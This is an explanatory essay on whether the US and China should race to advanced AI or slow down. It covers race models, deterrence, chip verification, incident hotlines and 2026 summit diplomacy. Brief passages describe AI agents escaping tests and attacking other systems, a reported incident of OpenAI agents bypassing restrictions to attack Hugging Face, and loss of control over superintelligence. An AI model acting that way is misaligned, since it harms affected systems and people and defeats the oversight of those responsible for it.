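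Even careful militaries cannot test how their AI systems will behave against a rival's, because each side keeps its systems secret. Suppose an American drone treats a sudden turn as the start of an attack, and a Chinese drone turns suddenly whenever another aircraft comes close. Both could pass every test at home and still start shooting at each other over the South China Sea. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on how far apart uncrewed aircraft should stay and what signals they should use, without revealing how the software works.

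## Whether to win the race or to slow it

If rivalry pushes governments to drop safeguards, a country can try to win quickly and restore them afterwards, or try to get both sides to slow down. People who want their country to win usually accept that racing is dangerous, but they think losing would be worse and that the country in front is best able to be careful.

### The case for winning

Countries that lead in a powerful technology often spread their values along with it. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes this view and gives the example of British law, language and institutions, which spread with British steam engines. A leader can also force others to accept a higher standard. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, foreign traders could have taken over the business, but the Royal Navy was strong enough to stop many of them.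 Over the next half-century it seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed some 150,000 people. Supporters of an American lead fear that China would spread its own norms in the same way if it led. Beijing requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," and Drexel reports that Chinese "smart city" systems are already bringing surveillance to poorer countries.

A lead can also give a country time to work on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and thought this period would be the most dangerous. A country with a lead of a year or two could use part of it to check its systems, while a country only a month or two ahead could not. In Armstrong's race model, too, a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety.

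The rival may not hold back. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable because, if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could break it and win before the other caught up. Such worries are reasonable, since the Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing a ban.

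Some people want a lead mainly to bargain from strength. Aschenbrenner suggested that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for common rules. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure their chip supplies, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. They would then use their military superiority as a threat and access to AI as an incentive, until most of the world had joined and the remaining adversaries found it better to stop competing. US officials also defend the lead as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions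 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These arguments are not fully consistent. If China never slows down, each month the United States uses for extra checks shrinks its lead over China by a month. The lead therefore has to be large, and the US government has to be willing to give up some of it, even after years of telling voters that every month counts.

Drexel, who works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that such a large lead is likely. Chinese developers trail American ones by months, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also doubts that values spread by themselves. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, yet China turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. Japan's leaders likewise imported British railways in the nineteenth century but modelled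 their constitution on Prussia's.

He still wants the United States to compete, but also by building democratic values into AI systems and selling them widely, and by leading the writing of international controls that serve its interests. His example is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors for other countries. This is an argument for a race to the top, although countries that receive reactors or AI systems can also misuse them.

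### How a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Suppose superintelligence really would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Then:

- A rival that expected to lose might attack or sabotage the leader's project before it finished, so the race could start a war between great powers.
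- A system strong enough to defeat another great power would be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever controlled the system could also overpower the winner's own courts, legislature and voters.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their term for a situation like the assurance game. Their conclusion depends on governments believing in the danger. A leader who is confident that his own engineers can control superintelligence will think it worth pursuing even if the rival holds back, so he still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

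Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but they also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. A loser with nuclear weapons, for example, could still threaten terrible retaliation. Aschenbrenner, however, expected superintelligence to find ways of disabling even a nuclear arsenal. That ability would make winning far more valuable, but it would also make the race more likely to cause a war, because the losing country would have a strong reason to attack before its rival gained it.

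Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. The best-known deterrence proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. The threat of sabotage might discourage states from racing for dominance. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas nobody knows exactly which AI project would justify an attack.

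Chinese critics object to the motives behind the American proposals. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) cites Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council as saying that Chinese state media accused Amodei of following a "cold war playbook." Amodei wants both to make AI safer and to stop chip sales to China. According to Kyle Chan of Brookings, this link between safety and export controls has made Beijing reluctant to discuss either subject separately. Measures that protect the lead therefore make it harder to reach the later bargain that the entente is meant to produce.

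Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want control over AI. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens Party rule and called for tighter control (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*). An American negotiator could appeal to that concern, but Chen is worried about the Party's power, so he may want quite different safeguards.

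### What racing is worth

Much of this disagreement comes down to how bad it would be if the rival won, and how much danger racing adds. Suppose a government rates its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at *v*. (In the race models, *v* is 1 minus enmity.) If *d* is the chance of disaster and *p* is the chance of winning when there is no disaster, the government can expect

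(1 − *d*) × (*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*).

Suppose that if both countries hold back, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If one country races alone, its chance of winning rises to 70% and the risk of disaster rises to 15%. These numbers are invented, but they don't obviously favor either side.

If *v* is 0.5, holding back is worth 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.713, and racing is worth 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.723, so racing is narrowly better. If *v* is 0.7, holding back is worth 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.808, and racing is worth only 0.85 × 0.91, or 0.774. The two options are equal when *v* is about 0.55, so a government should race only if it thinks a rival's victory would be worth less than about 55% as much as its own.

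That assumes that the rival does nothing in response. If the rival speeds up too, the odds return to even but the extra danger remains:

| | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 0.713 | 0.808 |
| **Only your country races** | 0.723 | 0.774 |
| **Both race** | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0.553 | 0.672 |

In both columns, the two countries do worse if they both race than if they both hold back. But governments race anyway because a country that holds back alone does worst of all, as the last row shows. If both governments put *v* at 0.5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if both put it at 0.7, they are in an assurance game.

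The table also assumes that two hurried programmes are no riskier than one, which favours the case for racing. If the risk with both racing were above about 21%, a government that put *v* at 0.7 would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. At a *v* of 0.5, the threshold would be about 26%.

Supporters of racing would dispute the 15%. If the leader uses its lead to work on safety, racing alone might raise the risk only to 10%. Racing is then worth 0.765 at a *v* of 0.5 and 0.819 at a *v* of 0.7, so it beats mutual restraint in both cases, provided that the rival still does not respond. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a government that has raced for years will stop when it gets ahead.

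The choice between winning the race and slowing it also depends on whose values are counted. If someone in Brazil thinks an American victory and a Chinese one would be equally good, they gain nothing when either country races, and they face three times the risk of disaster.

### If racing changes the winner

So far, victory has been worth 1 however the country achieved it. But to win, a country may expand surveillance, silence critics or give its president emergency powers. Suppose these changes reduce the value of its victory to *w*. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 × (0.7*w* + 0.3*v*).

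With *v* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.9, this comes to 0.663, well below the 0.713 for holding back. In fact, racing stops paying once the victory loses about 2% of its value. A government could still justify racing if it thought very badly of its rival, but the threshold moves quickly:

| Value of own victory after racing (*w*) | Racing alone pays if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 |

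In the bottom row, racing is worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. This is because the gain from racing is the difference in value between one's own victory and the rival's, and that difference shrinks as the winner becomes more like the rival.

The main reason for racing is the belief that the first country to reach superintelligence could stay in charge permanently. If that is true, the winner's institutions at that moment may last too, including any emergency powers. Supporters of racing may expect any damage to be temporary, because democracies often recover after an emergency and the American loyalty programme of 1947 did eventually end. But a government that races for a permanent lead cannot fairly count on such a recovery.

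A better objection is that holding back could also change a country. Americans who feared that China was about to dominate them might accept harsher security laws than Americans who felt safely ahead. If so, a victory would be worth less whether the country raced or held back, and the loss would count against racing only to the extent that racing caused a larger one.

### Minimum rules and how to check them

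Matched minimum rules are the most direct way to stop standards from falling. Each government promises to keep a short list of safeguards as long as the other does. A sensible list might include testing frontier models for help with biological weapons, protecting those models from theft, and reporting serious accidents. Each country could add stricter rules of its own.

The rules need not use the same wording. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, examines 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and finds that they pursue similar aims by different means. To keep AI decisions open to challenge, for example, the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials who have the final say, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to be told when AI has affected a decision about them. Turobov calls such arrangements functionally equivalent, which is a little generous, because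 knowing that AI rejected your application does not give you anyone who can overrule it. But the idea is useful. Washington could have independent auditors test a model and Beijing could use a ministry, provided that both tests would catch the same dangerous model.

In an assurance game, reliable checks may be all the two governments need. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so large data centres are hard to hide. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show the records matched the training it had declared.

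Inspectors could check a random sample of declared chips instead of every one. If a secret project used 1% of the declared chips and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance that they would miss it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But sampling declared chips would not reveal a project in an undeclared building, so inspectors would also need satellite images, records of chip sales and staff willing to report violations.

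*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Some of this technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing. Inspectors might also steal secrets, and a government might use the monitoring equipment to control its own companies.

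Verification works best for rules about large training runs. It is much harder to detect a new method that makes training cheaper, or to prove that an army has not removed a model's safeguards after the inspectors left. A treaty would probably have to start with the few things both sides can verify.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond human control. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

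### Hotlines and markets

An incident hotline requires much less of rivals than a treaty does. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospital computers, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. In a quick call, American officials could explain the accident and help them stop the agent. A similar incident happened within the United States in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

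Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can cooperate with China on AI incidents without trusting it, sharing American frontier models or slowing down. Both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through the software and supply chains they share. Disclosure is the weak point, because whoever reports a failure helps everyone else but bears the embarrassment and may show attackers where to look.

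A government that had attacked on purpose could also use a hotline to claim it was an accident, so the caller would need to send evidence at once, such as the agent's logs and instructions for shutting it down. A hotline only limits the damage after an accident and does not require anyone to test a model beforehand.

Governments can use access to their markets to press foreign companies, as in the California effect. If a large group of countries applied the same tests to American and Chinese systems, companies in both the United States and China would have a reason to pass them. The United States could also require Chinese developers to accept inspections in order to buy its chips. But Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own (AsiaOne). If China wants to do without American chips,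 its developers will not accept much inspection to get them.

### Slowing only as far as a lead allows

Even if neither side can check the other, the country in front can slow down without falling behind. The News International reports that Amodei thinks the United States can slow down only to the extent that China won't catch up.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and drops to half speed, while China continues at full speed. China closes the gap by half a month every month, so the lead lasts a year. In that year the United States makes six months of progress, which leaves six extra months for safety work. A complete stop would also provide six extra months. However a country spreads its slowdown, it cannot gain more time than its initial lead before its rival catches up.

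That changes if the rival depends on the leader. Hyams argues that much of China's progress comes from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, so slowing American progress would probably slow China's too. If half of China's progress depended on American models, China would slow to three-quarters speed if the United States slowed to half. The six-month lead would then last two years and add twelve months for safety work.

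Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, is on the board of a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. He notes that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, but he may be underestimating China's position. If Chinese companies can stay within months of the leaders with so little computing power, they must be either copying very effectively or using their chips very well. If they are using their chips well, they would keep advancing when American companies slowed down.

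### The call to "pace the frontier"

By September 2026, American companies were publicly discussing a slowdown. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In early September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported, he made proposals at several levels:

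- Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. It would do this whether or not others followed.
- Democracies should agree on safety standards.
- They should then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too.

Sarah Heck, who runs public policy at Anthropic, also asked the US government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. She wanted the law to require tests of frontier models and to let the government block unsafe ones.

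OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators access as well. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI sells Anthropic much of its computing power, wrote that "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Competitors rarely ask for limits on their own business, so these endorsements are some evidence that the labs felt stuck in a race they disliked.

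Critics also see it as evidence of self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. The outside evaluators answer part of this criticism, because they burden the company without restricting its competitors. But a licensing law or a ban on chip sales could protect the companies already in front. Even sincere executives need to know that their competitors will slow down too. Anthropic has changed its mind more than once about the value of slowing down alone.

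Trump's answer was "Whoever wins AI wins," which excludes the possibility that both countries lose. In the calculation above, that amounts to setting *v* to zero and omitting *d*. Still, he was about to host the one person who could make a slowdown mutual.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House in late September 2026, their second meeting that year. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

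Even the name of the talks caused some confusion. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both countries would refer to AI as "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The two statements otherwise match closely, so the countries did reach an agreement, though a small one.

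Neither text specified which incidents would justify a call. An escaped agent that had reached the other country's power grid clearly would. The choice is harder if an American company finds during a test that its unreleased model can break into banks. China would want to know, but the company would reveal a dangerous ability to a rival. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

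On 10 November Bessent described more ambitious plans. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing testing methods would be a first step towards matched rules, because the two governments cannot compare standards until each knows how the other tests. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards.

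Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China and on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. Trump and Xi then met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

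Bessent made the most important claim about the Shenzhen meeting the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general call for human control, and Bessent described no way to check the promise. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or that a general approves a whole campaign, and a single drone strike might not count as a "major" operation.

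Bessent insisted that this promise had "nothing to do with competition." If he is right, which he may be, the promise would be easier to keep, since neither country wants machines to start a war. A promise to delay a powerful model would be much harder to keep, because one side would have to give up something it wanted. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks farm trade is easier to agree on than AI and could help the two governments build trust.
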